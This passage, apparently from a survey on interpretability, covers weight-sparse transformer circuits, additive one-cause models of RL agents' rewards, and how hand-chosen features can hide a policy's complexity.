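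In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. These parts, called circuits, had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

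The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. The models could still do the tasks when everything outside the circuits was replaced with average values, but they performed much worse when the circuits were removed.

Another circuit determines whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The account therefore predicted a failure outside the examples used to find the circuit, as the fading routes in Sokoban did.

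These circuits explain only part of a model. Each circuit covers one task with two possible answers, and its parts may do other things too. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and only nine of these belong to the circuit. The tests relied on samples of inputs, so they don't prove that the explanations hold for every input.

Sparsity can make a network's properties easier to prove, as it did for the planning policies studied by Selvey and colleagues. A sparse network may also have no path from some inputs to an output, which proves that the output does not depend on those inputs.

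Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed total size, sparser models predicted code less well. Making the whole model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits. However, they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They consider sparse models extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also report early results from training a sparse model to follow an existing dense one, with extra layers that translate between the two.

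*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) builds on this work by testing whether single weights have understandable functions. It examines one of the sparse code models, a sparse and a dense model of simple stories, and an ordinary language model. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights are interpretable on their own, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones. This makes the sparse models easier to inspect, but explaining each weight separately would still take millions of explanations for a model with ten million non-zero weights. A short account would also have to describe patterns that many weights share.

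### One cause for the outcome

It may be possible to predict how well an agent does from a much simpler model, without predicting each of its actions. Kekić and colleagues add small random changes to an agent's actions and record how these affect its total reward $Y$. They then look for a single quantity $Z$ that accounts for the differences:

$$Z = \sum_{j}\sum_t g_{j,t}(X_t^j), \qquad Y = \alpha Z + \text{noise}.$$

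$X_t^j$ is the value of feature or action $j$ at step $t$, and each $g_{j,t}$ is a learned curve. Because the effects are added together, a reader can see which values at which times go with high or low rewards. The method also learns how a change to the actions should shift $Z$. Changing the actions and then computing $Z$ and $Y$ should give nearly the same result as making the matching change in the simple model.

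This is how Kekić and colleagues found the pendulum agent's preference for one direction. According to the simple model, another pendulum agent would do better with more torque in the negative direction near the end of a run. The researchers checked and found that this agent often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then swung it through a full turn. For a simulated robot that plays table tennis, the model linked low rewards to swinging the arm forward too early and to balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table. The positions of 400 missed balls supported the second finding.

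The method doesn't change the policy, so it doesn't reduce its reward. But it leaves out most of a complete explanation, since nobody can work out the agent's next action from $Z$. It also provides no certificate. Kekić and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of systems, any exact reduction is unique except for its scale and starting point. They prove that one exists only for a narrower class, in which the effect of a change on the outcome is proportional to its size. A pendulum is unlikely to belong to this narrower class, because doubling a helpful push can send it past the top. Developers can choose simple curves for $g_{j,t}$, but they can't ensure that one cause explains the rewards well, because this depends on the environment as well as the policy.

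### Complexity that moves into the features

All these accounts start from a given set of features, and a developer can make a policy look simple by choosing those features cleverly. In the extreme case, a large network computes a feature called "should brake", and the policy brakes when that feature is on. This policy depends on one binary feature and is additive, monotonic and memoryless. The account fits on one line, but it doesn't explain how the network computes the feature, which is the difficult part.

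Less extreme versions are common. Wang and colleagues' small policies take features from a perception network as input, but their trees describe the policies' units in terms of the environment's true state. The trees therefore don't explain how the perception network computes features from an image. The codes in Koul and colleagues' finite-state machines also come from trained networks. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees matched the original policies much better with hand-designed features than with raw observations.

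A fair measure of length must therefore include the program that computes the features, and the certificate must cover that program too. The added length varies. Kekić and colleagues replaced the pendulum's two coordinates with its angle, which takes one line of trigonometry. But they say policies with image inputs may need further steps, such as dividing the image into objects, and those steps could require a network larger than the policy.

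Moving complexity into the features can still be worthwhile if people can check those features separately. A car's speed may come from a complicated sensor, but an engineer can compare its readings with those of another instrument, and many policies can use the same sensor. A feature like "should brake" has no independent measurement to check it against.
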